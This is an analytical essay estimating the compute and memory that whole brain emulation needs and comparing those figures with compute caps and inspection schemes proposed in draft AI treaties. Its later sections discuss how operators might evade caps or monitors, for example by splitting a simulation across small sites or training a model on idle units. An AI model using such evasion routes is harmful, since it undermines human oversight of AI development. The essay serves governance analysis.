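In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith arrived at far smaller numbers. He asked how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. One of his methods counts the spikes that arrive at synapses, which he puts at 10^13 to 10^15 per second, and allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each:

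10^13 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, or 0.01 H100-equivalents

10^15 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s, or 101 H100-equivalents

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s, about one H100, would be enough.

Software can match a person's abilities without working the way a brain does. Its programmers can choose any algorithm that works, including one that suits the hardware, and it need not contain anybody's memories. Sandberg and Bostrom make a similar point about ordinary computers. If a user only wants the result of an old program's calculation, a new machine can compute it directly without imitating every step the old one took. Somebody copying a particular brain has much less freedom, because the brain's identity depends on those steps and on the details it stores.

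Part of the gap between Carlsmith's range and level 4 comes from how synapse updates are counted. Sandberg and Bostrom update every synapse 1,000 times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. If each of their 10^15 synapses instead received one spike per second and each spike required 10 FLOP, the total would be 10^16 FLOP/s, well inside Carlsmith's range. An emulation with simple neurons might therefore need no more arithmetic than he estimates. But it would still have to store all its synapses, so his figure is a poor guide to the size of machine it needs.

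### The 2025 brain emulation report

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing resources needed to emulate the brains of a worm, a fruit fly, a mouse and a human, using two kinds of model. The simpler one has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and synapses whose effect rises and then fades after each spike. In the more complex one, each neuron has five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, and synapses weaken or strengthen for a few seconds with use. Both omit neuromodulators, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and long-term changes to synapses, so neither could form new memories.

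They conclude that one modern GPU could emulate the worm or the fly, and that a mouse would need a fairly small cluster. A human brain would need a large cluster, but no larger than Colossus, the cluster of 100,000 H100s that the AI company xAI had assembled by the time they wrote.

The project's leader, Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), gives numbers for the simplest neurons. The table converts them.

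| Brain | FLOP/s | H100-equivalents | Memory | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 5 to 10 quadrillion | 5 to 10 | 1 to 2 terabytes | 13 to 25 |
| Human | About 10^19 | 10,100 | 1 to 3 petabytes | 12,500 to 37,500 |

Schons says these brains would need about 20 and 20,000 GPUs, respectively. Both counts are within the range for memory and higher than the arithmetic requires.

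Published estimates agree less on the arithmetic needed than on the memory. Zanichelli and colleagues' figure for a mouse, 0.1 quadrillion FLOP/s, is 50 to 100 times lower than Schons's. Schons also says a simple neuron needs one to ten million operations per second, which for 86 billion neurons comes to only 87 to 870 H100-equivalents. The most likely explanation is a difference in method. Updating 100 trillion synapses every 0.1 milliseconds, at 10 FLOP each, takes exactly 10^19 FLOP/s. An event-driven program avoids most of that work by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to save a few orders of magnitude.

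For mammals, they name memory capacity and the bandwidth of the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks. They don't estimate how fast the links must be for each species, and their memory figures assume that the links are fast enough, which they admit may not be true. Bandwidth has grown more slowly than computing speed. Peak computing speed has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and link bandwidth 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, computing speed grows by a factor of 59,000 at these rates, memory bandwidth by 110 and link bandwidth by 29.

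The estimates also leave out the computing needed to fit a model to data before running it. Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate that amount. Fitting could easily take more computing than running the finished model, since it means simulating the brain, or parts of it, repeatedly with different settings.

### Why the figures vary so much

Sandberg and Bostrom quote a formula for the cost of simulating one biological second in fixed steps:

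(FLOP per neuron update × neurons ÷ time step) + (FLOP per synaptic event × firing rate × neurons × synapses per neuron)

Take 86 billion point neurons, 10 FLOP per update, steps of 0.1 milliseconds, 100 trillion synapses, one spike per neuron per second and one FLOP per event:

8.6 × 10^15 + 10^14 = 8.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 9 H100-equivalents

Sandberg and Bostrom's figures from level 4 onwards and Schons's for a human brain are all higher than this, mostly because they include more detail in the neurons or more work at the synapses. The next table varies only the neurons and leaves out the synapses.

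| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | H100-equivalents for 86 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Point neuron | 100,000 | 9 |
| 5 compartments, 1,200 FLOP per millisecond each | 6 million | 520 |
| 1,000 compartments, 1,000 FLOP per millisecond each | 1 billion | 87,000 |
| 10,000 compartments, 1,000 FLOP per millisecond each | 10 billion | 870,000 |

The time step matters most when the program updates everything at every step. An H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes of memory once. If synapses fill that memory and all of them are updated every 0.1 milliseconds of biological time, the simulation will run at least 240 times slower than real time, however fast the chip can calculate. With steps of 1 millisecond, it would still be 24 times too slow. To reach real time with the shorter step, the operator would have to spread the synapses over 240 times as many chips and leave most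 of their memory empty. At 7 bytes per synapse, a human brain would need about 2 million H100s. An older estimate in Sandberg and Bostrom's appendix assumes an update only every 10 milliseconds but still needs 256,000 terabytes per second of memory traffic, which is what 76,000 H100s can read.

Updating synapses only when spikes arrive removes most of this traffic, and the remainder depends on the firing rate. At one spike per second and 7 bytes per synapse, reading the active synapses would take the memory bandwidth of about 210 H100s, and at ten spikes per second it would take about 2,100. Both are below the 8,750 H100s needed to store the synapses, although real programs read memory much less efficiently than in this calculation.

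Skipping ahead to a neuron's next input doesn't save time if the neuron has 10,000 synapses whose inputs each fire once a second, because a spike then arrives every 0.1 milliseconds on average. The method is also hard to use with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons because their voltages and currents change continuously between spikes.

Estimates of the storage needed for a human brain range from 0.7 to 25 petabytes because both the number of synapses and the bytes needed per synapse are uncertain. The low estimate is for 100 trillion synapses at 7 bytes each. The high estimate, equal to the memory of 312,500 H100s, is for a quadrillion synapses at the 25 bytes each that Golosio and colleagues needed.

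Plasticity adds to both storage and traffic, because the program must record recent activity at each synapse and write back any new strength. Leaving plasticity out of an emulation would be hard to defend. Sandberg and Bostrom require even a generic human emulation, which does not yet resemble any particular person, to have the full human capacity for learning.

All these conversions assume that chips run at their peak speed. Feng and colleagues reached about 1% of peak in their human-sized simulation. At that rate, estimates based on arithmetic alone rise a hundredfold, so nine H100-equivalents become 900, and level 5 needs 100 million to a billion.

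An early measured run shows how these factors add up. In 2006, researchers simulated 22 million neurons with six compartments each and 11 billion synapses, on part of an IBM Blue Gene rated at 11.5 trillion FLOP/s. One second of activity took 5,942 seconds:

11.5 trillion × 5,942 ÷ 11 billion = 6.2 million FLOP of capacity per synapse

Scaled up to 100 trillion synapses in real time, the 2006 run would need 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 630,000 H100-equivalents. Counting only the equations for 86 billion five-compartment neurons gave 520 H100-equivalents. Most of the load in the 2006 run came from the synapses, each of which had three changing quantities. Better software would do the same job with less computing power, so the 630,000 figure is not a forecast, but it suggests that estimates can be far too low when they count only the neurons' equations.

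### How much detail an emulation needs

Emulation rests on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. There must be a level between atoms and the whole brain at which a modeller can replace the small, fast processes with a simple summary of their effects. Physicists can predict how a laser's light builds up without following each atom, and programmers can emulate an old computer without modelling the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids have no such level. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains also lack one.

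A fairly simple summary may work partly because brains are noisy. A brain responds slightly differently each time it receives the same input, yet the person remains recognisably the same, so an emulation should tolerate errors smaller than this variation. There is also some evidence that simple measurements can be used in place of modelling complicated chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues cite work on mouse cortex in which a synapse's size reliably predicted its strength, so a modeller might not need to track the molecules that produce that strength.

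The fruit fly provides a more direct test. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model of the fly's brain from its real wiring diagram and very simple neurons. Schons reports that when the group fed sugar signals into the model's taste neurons, the activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and that the model reproduced feeding and grooming responses. But most of the modelled brain was silent in these tests, and the model did not fly, court or learn. The result suggests that wiring alone explains a good deal about reflexes, but it is weak evidence about memory or personality.

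One reason to expect that an emulation will need more detail is that a stretch of dendrite (a branch that receives input) can produce its own local spike when several inputs arrive together, which a point neuron cannot reproduce. At the 2007 workshop, the neuroscientist John Fiala argued that level 4 might capture what is specific to an individual brain, but that level 6 or deeper was probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels, chemical messengers and unreliable synapses contribute to the brain's computation. Others thought capturing those individual properties would need at least level 5.

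Small causes can also have large effects. Researchers have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron. The argument from noise is only a partial answer to this. Random errors may cancel out, but omitting a process that always pushes in the same direction, such as a hormone that shifts mood, produces an error that grows as the emulation runs.

A simplified model may fit recorded activity but still go wrong in a situation nobody recorded, because many different circuits can produce the same activity. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, ask whether the brain's complexity will be a bigger challenge than its size, now that supercomputers are nearly large enough.

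Sandberg and Bostrom suggest finding out how much detail to keep by building the most detailed model possible and simplifying it until its behaviour noticeably changes. Zanichelli and colleagues would begin with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, because researchers can record and map much more of their brains. A current benchmark for zebrafish gives a model 10 seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons and scores its prediction of the next 30 seconds. The recordings have one frame per second, far too slow to show whether a model gets the timing of individual spikes right.

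Until such tests exist, builders won't know what they can safely leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore expect that early emulations may need more detail than later ones. A forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute, their former institute at Oxford, samples the required level at random, with an average more detailed than level 5. Point neurons thus look more like a lower limit than a best guess, and the first human emulation could need a much larger computer than later ones.

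### When the hardware and data might be ready

Sandberg and Bostrom extended past trends in computing prices to estimate when the computing power in their table would become affordable. On a budget of $1 million, they expected enough for level 4 in 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, and in 2042 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. The 2019 estimate was too early, since $1 million in mid-2025 bought about 32 H100s, which provide a thirtieth of the 10^18 FLOP/s in their table. For level 5 on a budget of $1 billion, the two trends gave 2022 and 2049. The ten million H100s needed for level 5 would have cost about $300 billion in 2025.

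*Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* (Igarashi, 2025) extends trends in supercomputers and also in the collection of biological data, which includes classifying cell types, mapping connections and recording neural activity. If those trends continue, a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain could arrive around 2034 and one of a marmoset, a small monkey, around 2044. A human one would probably come later.

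In 2019, Igarashi and colleagues expected the exascale computers of the 2020s, about 100 times as fast as the K computer, to run realistic spiking simulations of a whole human brain. Researchers have since simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but without its cell types and connections. A freeze on chip progress would delay any of these dates that depend on faster supercomputers, unless someone built a larger machine from existing chips.

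However, the main barrier to better models is the lack of good experimental data, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), so hardware may not determine the date. Neuroscientists are also much less optimistic about emulations than Igarashi is about simulations. In *What are memories made of?*, a survey of neuroscientists, the median respondent expected the first mouse emulation around 2065 and the first human emulation around 2125, and gave a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075.

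Schons is more hopeful and suggests that a human emulation could be built in the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many people. Such a model would have no particular person's memories, so its builders might be able to regenerate some of its synapses instead of storing them. Schons considers emulating one individual a further and more speculative step.

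## Setting the limits against the simulations

A site with JUPITER's roughly 24,000 H100-equivalents could repeat the largest AI training run of 2025 in about eight months. JUPITER is also the only GPU machine for which anybody has projected a network of 100 trillion stored synapses, so a cap low enough to prevent the training run would also rule out that simulation. The effect of a cap on machines that pair ordinary processors with a lot of memory is less clear. Some could hold a human-sized network under a cap of a few thousand H100-equivalents, but they probably couldn't run it in real time.

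| Simulation | Machine | H100-equivalents | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical microcircuit | 4 Graphcore IPUs | 1.4 | 77,000 | 300 million | Point | 0.044 |
| 128 linked areas | 128 SuperMUC-NG servers | 2 | 17 million | 100 billion | Point, fixed schedule | 15.7 |
| Macaque visual cortex | 32 V100s | 4 | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | Point | 15 |
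| Cortical sheet | K computer | 8 to 33 | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | Point | 322 to 350 |
| Random network, 2014 | K computer | 11 to 43 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Point | 2,482 |
| Random network, 2018 | K computer | 11 to 43 | 1.51 billion | 16.8 trillion | Point | About 800 |
| Cerebellum | K computer | 11 to 43 | 68.6 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point | 578 |
| Digital Brain | 14,012 GPUs | 306 to 610 | 86 billion | 23.9 to 47.8 trillion | Point | 65 to 119 |
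| NEST GPU test network | 1,024 A100s | 320 | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | Point | Only on a graph |
| Human-scale MONET | Fugaku | 660 or more | 45 billion | 35 trillion | Point | Not published |
| Mouse cortex | Fugaku | 1,990 | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | 32 |
| CerebroSim | LineShine | 9,000 to 17,900 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Unknown |
| NEST GPU projection | JUPITER | 24,000 | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Point | No estimate |

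The real-time factors are only roughly comparable, because a network runs more slowly when its neurons fire more often. Lu and colleagues cite an older cat-sized network, with 0.89 trillion synapses, that ran 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second its average neuron fired. At an average of four spikes per second, it would have run about 2,600 times slower than real time.

The mouse and macaque models have almost the same number of synapses, but the mouse model ran half as fast on hardware with about 500 times the rating. Most of the difference comes from simulating the branches of the mouse neurons, and some comes from spreading the small mouse network over nearly all of Fugaku.

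### What fits under each cap

On the assumptions used for the earlier caps, 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, each H100-equivalent performs about 3.12 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. For JUPITER:

24,000 × 3.12 × 10^22 = 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year

5 × 10^26 ÷ 7.5 × 10^26 = 0.67 years, or 8 months

The next table applies the same rate to each cap. Each row lists only the simulations that fit under its cap but not under the caps in earlier rows.

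| Cap (H100-equivalents) | Origin of the figure | Largest one-year run | Simulations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | MIRI draft treaty | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Microcircuit, linked areas, macaque cortex |
| 101 | ControlAI licence | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | All four K computer runs |
| 1,010 | Keep the Future Human, clusters | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Digital Brain, NEST GPU test, perhaps MONET |
| 3,200 | Holds a one-year run to 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Mouse cortex |
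| 16,000 | Just prevents a one-year repeat of 2025's largest run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | CerebroSim, by its 16-bit speed |
| 101,000 | Executive Order 14110 | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | NEST GPU projection |

A cap of 3,200 chips would exclude JUPITER by a wide margin. At the projected 4.2 billion synapses per chip, 3,200 of JUPITER's chips would hold about 13 trillion synapses, or 13% of the total in a human brain.

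The closest case is the smallest part of LineShine that could run CerebroSim's whole human-sized network, 4,608 nodes. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, gives each node's speed as 482.4 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,920 trillion operations per second with 8-bit integers. The two speeds lead to different ratings:

482.4 × 16 = 7,718 TPP per node, or 2,250 H100-equivalents for 4,608 nodes

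1,920 × 8 = 15,360 TPP per node, or 4,470 H100-equivalents for 4,608 nodes

So whether the 4,608 nodes fit under a cap of 3,200 depends on which measure is used. TPP uses the highest score, so a strict regulator would use 4,470 and exclude them. But the nodes don't support 8-bit floating-point numbers, and developers seldom train large models entirely in integers. With 16-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, the nodes would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, a third of what the cap is meant to allow. A regulator concerned only with training could reasonably allow them.

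An emulation would need more of the machine's nodes, because the smallest configuration may depend on regenerating synapses instead of storing them. Storing them with CerebroSim's present software would take roughly 13,700 nodes, which is 6,700 H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed and 13,300 by TPP, both above 3,200. More compact software might need fewer nodes, since the synapses would take 2.5 petabytes at 25 bytes each and 4,608 nodes have 2.65 petabytes of memory.

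### What real time would take

The measured runs also give a rough estimate of the hardware needed to simulate 100 trillion synapses in real time. The calculation multiplies each machine's rating by its real-time factor, divides by the number of synapses simulated and scales the result up to 100 trillion. It assumes that a larger network on a larger machine would run just as efficiently.

| Run | H100-equivalents for 100 trillion synapses in real time |
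|---|---|
| Microcircuit, one server with two AMD processors | 3,400 |
| Microcircuit, one RTX 4090 | 30,000 |
| 128 linked areas | 31,000 |
| Cortical sheet, K computer | 43,000 |
| Digital Brain | 42,000 to 166,000 |
| Random network of 2018, K computer | 200,000 |
| Macaque visual cortex, 32 V100s | 250,000 |
| Random network of 2014, K computer | 960,000 |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 245 million |

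The K computer's figures use its TPP, and its raw speed would give about a quarter as much. Even so, only the AMD server and, if measured by raw speed, the cortical sheet fall below 16,000. The server is also the least reliable guide to a whole brain, because it ran a tiny network on a single machine, with no delays from waiting for others. The network of 128 linked areas also ran on ordinary processors, and it needed about nine times as much rated capacity per synapse. The table omits the microcircuit's record on four IPUs because those chips have so little memory that storing a whole brain's synapses alone would take 1.3 million of them.

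On this evidence, a flat cap that prevented a one-year repeat of 2025's largest training run would also prevent a real-time simulation of a human-sized brain with existing software, even with point neurons. Estimates for point neurons based on arithmetic alone are 9 to 900 H100-equivalents, which would fit under a cap of 3,200, and better software could bring the computing needed in practice closer to those estimates.

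Running slower than real time helps only up to a point. The rating a site needs is the larger of:

- the rating of the hardware that holds the synapses;
- the real-time rating divided by the slowdown.

At the efficiency of the 128 linked areas, a simulation ten times slower than real time would need 3,100 H100-equivalents, just under the cap of 3,200. Slowing it further could reduce this to about 2,000, but no lower, because that is the combined rating of the 128,000 servers needed to hold the synapses at the density of that test. With H100s, memory sets a much higher minimum of 31,250 chips at 25 bytes per synapse. Schöfmann and colleagues found that their simulation stayed accurate with 16-bit weights, which would cut the synapse itself from 7 bytes to 5. Even at 5 bytes per synapse, 100 trillion synapses would fill 6,250 H100s, which exceeds the cap however slowly the simulation runs.

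### A flat cap on every site

A flat cap of 3,200 would rule out JUPITER and the whole of LineShine but allow Fugaku. It would also affect many scientists who don't study brains. The LineShine projects that Dongarra describes include a climate forecast on 20,000 nodes and a search through 10 trillion possible drug molecules on 20,480 nodes. Governments would therefore face pressure to exempt supercomputers from the start, whatever they thought of emulation.

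A flat cap also gives the wrong incentives on hardware. CerebroSim sustained only 1.1% of its nodes' 64-bit peak, and 0.3% of the 16-bit speed that a cap might count. LineShine reached a similar speed, about 22 quadrillion FLOP/s, on HPCG, a benchmark that spends most of its time fetching scattered data from memory. Fugaku scored 13 quadrillion on the same test, according to Dongarra. That is about 60% of LineShine's score, although Fugaku's rating is at most a fifth of LineShine's. Under a fixed limit on H100-equivalents, a laboratory that wanted to simulate brains would do better to build another Fugaku than another LineShine.

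A cap on electricity would have the opposite effect. Fugaku draws about 28 megawatts and LineShine 42, so new machines like either would exceed the 20-megawatt threshold in S. 4214. Both also supply well over 20 kilowatts to each cabinet. Yet 20 megawatts can run 14,000 H100s, which together have more than six times Fugaku's rating. The 4,608 LineShine nodes would fall below the 20-megawatt threshold, at about 8.6 megawatts.

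### A cap on unmonitored sites only

Under the draft treaty, all the machines in the first table could operate at declared sites, so the rating would matter less than what inspectors could verify. On the same assumptions as before, a site of JUPITER's size would reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in 12 hours. When somebody suspects a site, Article X gives the state 24 hours to let inspectors in, and the run could be over by then. The treaty therefore requires continuous verification at every declared cluster.

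Scher and colleagues list measurements of power, heat and network traffic among the methods inspectors could use. A large simulation should produce quite different readings from AI training, because it leaves most of the arithmetic units idle and sends huge numbers of tiny messages, while training keeps the matrix units busy and moves data in large blocks. But a dishonest operator could use the idle units to train a model alongside the simulation.

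The rule best suited to this problem is the treaty's optional limit on a chip's rate of arithmetic. Suppose inspectors held every chip in JUPITER to 2% of its 16-bit speed:

24,000 × 990 trillion × 0.02 = 4.75 × 10^17 FLOP/s

At that rate, the site would take 33 years to repeat the largest run of 2025. A simulation of point neurons might hardly slow down, judging by the share of peak that CerebroSim used. The site would still reach 10^24 FLOP in 24 days, so it would need inspectors, but they would have much more time to notice a violation.

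Such a limit could hinder simulations of detailed neurons more, because solving the neurons' equations takes more arithmetic. Switching off only the matrix units might hinder these simulations less. CerebroSim uses LineShine's matrix units to generate the random numbers from which it rebuilds its synapses, but an emulation that stored its synapses would not need to do this.

Inspectors would also need to trust the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could resist a state trying to break them in secret. They think refitting existing chips could then take another one to two years.

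### Counting memory or limiting the links

Counting memory as well as speed would remove the advantage of machines like LineShine. The treaty's alternative definition, scaled up from 16 H100s to 3,200, would allow 256 terabytes of accelerator memory. Storing 100 trillion synapses takes 500 terabytes at 5 bytes per synapse and 2,500 terabytes at 25 bytes. How far LineShine's nodes would exceed the limit depends on which memory the definition counts. The fast memory on 4,608 nodes comes to 295 terabytes, slightly over the limit, but their total memory is ten times the limit.

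Restricting memory as well would do little to prevent training. Too little memory can make a large model impractical to train, but the cap on speed already limits the total FLOP. Restricting memory would mostly hinder programs that store a lot of data and do little arithmetic with it.

Slower links between chips would hurt both training and simulation. Feng and colleagues report the size and number of CerebroSim's messages, from which one can estimate the traffic. If each process sends one average message per step to its 19,000 or so targets, and each node has 16 processes, a node receives up to:

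357 bytes × 19,000 × 16 = 108 million bytes per step

LineShine's links carry 1,600 gigabits per second to each node, so this would take about 0.54 milliseconds. Each step covers 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, so communication alone would limit the simulation to about a fifth of real-time speed. The actual load may be lower, since processes on the same node could share the spikes they receive. If inspectors cut each node's links to 25 gigabits per second, the figure the treaty uses to define a networked cluster, one step would take 35 milliseconds and the simulation would run about 350 times slower than real time.

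Adding delay to the links would be an even worse way to separate brain simulations from AI training. If a simulation exchanges spikes 10,000 times per biological second, an extra millisecond per exchange would limit it to a tenth of real-time speed at most. Training can be arranged so that groups of chips exchange results only every few seconds, so an extra millisecond would barely slow it.

Biological delays would partly make up for the slow links between nodes, since CerebroSim's messages have an average of 7.6 milliseconds to arrive if each step is 0.1 milliseconds. A program could keep nearby neurons on the same node and use the slow links mainly for spikes that don't need to arrive quickly. But developers would have to design the software around the restriction, and any urgent spikes between nodes would still limit the simulation's speed.

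### One emulation on several sites

A group could try to avoid a cap by splitting an emulation among small sites. Storing the synapses on H100s would take about 550 to 2,000 sites of 16 chips each. With ordinary servers like those in JURECA-DC, six sites would be enough at 25 bytes per synapse, because servers with a combined rating of 16 H100-equivalents have about 470 terabytes of memory.

The distance between sites would make it difficult to run a simulation across them in real time. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so spikes that must arrive within 0.1 milliseconds could travel no further than 20 kilometres, even with no other delays. If all the connections between sites had delays of at least 1 millisecond, as those between areas do in one version of the macaque model, the sites could be up to 200 kilometres apart.

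A slow emulation would not have this problem. At the efficiency of the 128 linked areas, six sites with a combined rating of 96 would run about 320 times slower than real time. A biological delay of 0.1 milliseconds would then last 32 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel 6,400 kilometres. The traffic would be modest too. If 86 billion neurons fired once per second and every spike went to one other site as a 37-bit number:

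86 billion × 37 bits ÷ 320 = 10 gigabits per second

That is below the treaty's threshold of 25 gigabits per second, but the same traffic would reach about 3,200 gigabits per second if the simulation ran in real time. Even below the threshold, the six sites would count as one covered cluster, because the treaty also covers chips networked to perform workloads together. However, inspectors might struggle to find six rooms of ordinary servers that exchange so little data.

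The simulator OACM, by Feng and colleagues, can correct for late spikes, which might help when sites are far apart. However, its machines must still stop at regular intervals to confirm they have received every message, and late spikes would be common between distant sites. An emulation controlling a physical body also could not take back a movement it had already made.

### An exception for declared simulations

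A treaty could instead exempt simulations by name, and the medical case for doing so is strong. The University of Electro-Communications says researchers could use the simulated mouse cortex to follow how damage from Alzheimer's disease or epilepsy spreads, and to test treatments safely. Feng and colleagues hope to use CerebroSim for virtual drug screening.

But the same paper describes CerebroSim as a testbed for brain-inspired algorithms and hardware, and the OACM paper describes the brain as a blueprint for overcoming the weaknesses of modern AI. An enforcer could cite both descriptions as reasons to refuse an exception, since the draft treaty lists brain-inspired AI among the fields it might later restrict.

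Enforcers would also object more broadly that any site exempted for simulation could train AI. LineShine, for example, would perform 10^26 FLOP in about five months at the 7.92 × 10^18 FLOP/s that TOP500 reports for it on a mixed-precision benchmark, though Tom's Hardware says this score limits its usefulness for AI. Real training would be slower, but the machine already runs a library compatible with PyTorch, a standard tool for training AI, and scientists have used it to train models with billions of parameters. An exception should therefore cover a particular program, and the site that runs it should stay under inspection.

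Scher and colleagues answer the general form of this objection by comparing their approach with nuclear safeguards. Countries without nuclear weapons may keep nuclear material if inspectors can confirm that they use it peacefully. Similarly, countries could keep AI chips for permitted work under monitoring. This is a good answer to secret training, but it does not stop a government from expelling the inspectors and using the chips openly. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying the chips and the factories that make them could give the world a decade or more to respond. They still propose keeping the chips because they think strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough.

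A site like JUPITER would need about eight months to repeat 2025's largest run, so other countries would have that long to respond. A flat cap of 3,200 chips per site would extend that to five years, unless the government moved chips from several sites into one. A limit built into the chips would help only if the government could not remove it.

Monitoring would be less useful once an emulation could think. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify whether somebody is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. Inspectors at an emulation site could confirm that nobody was training a model there, but would find it much harder to tell whether the emulated person was working out how to build an AI.
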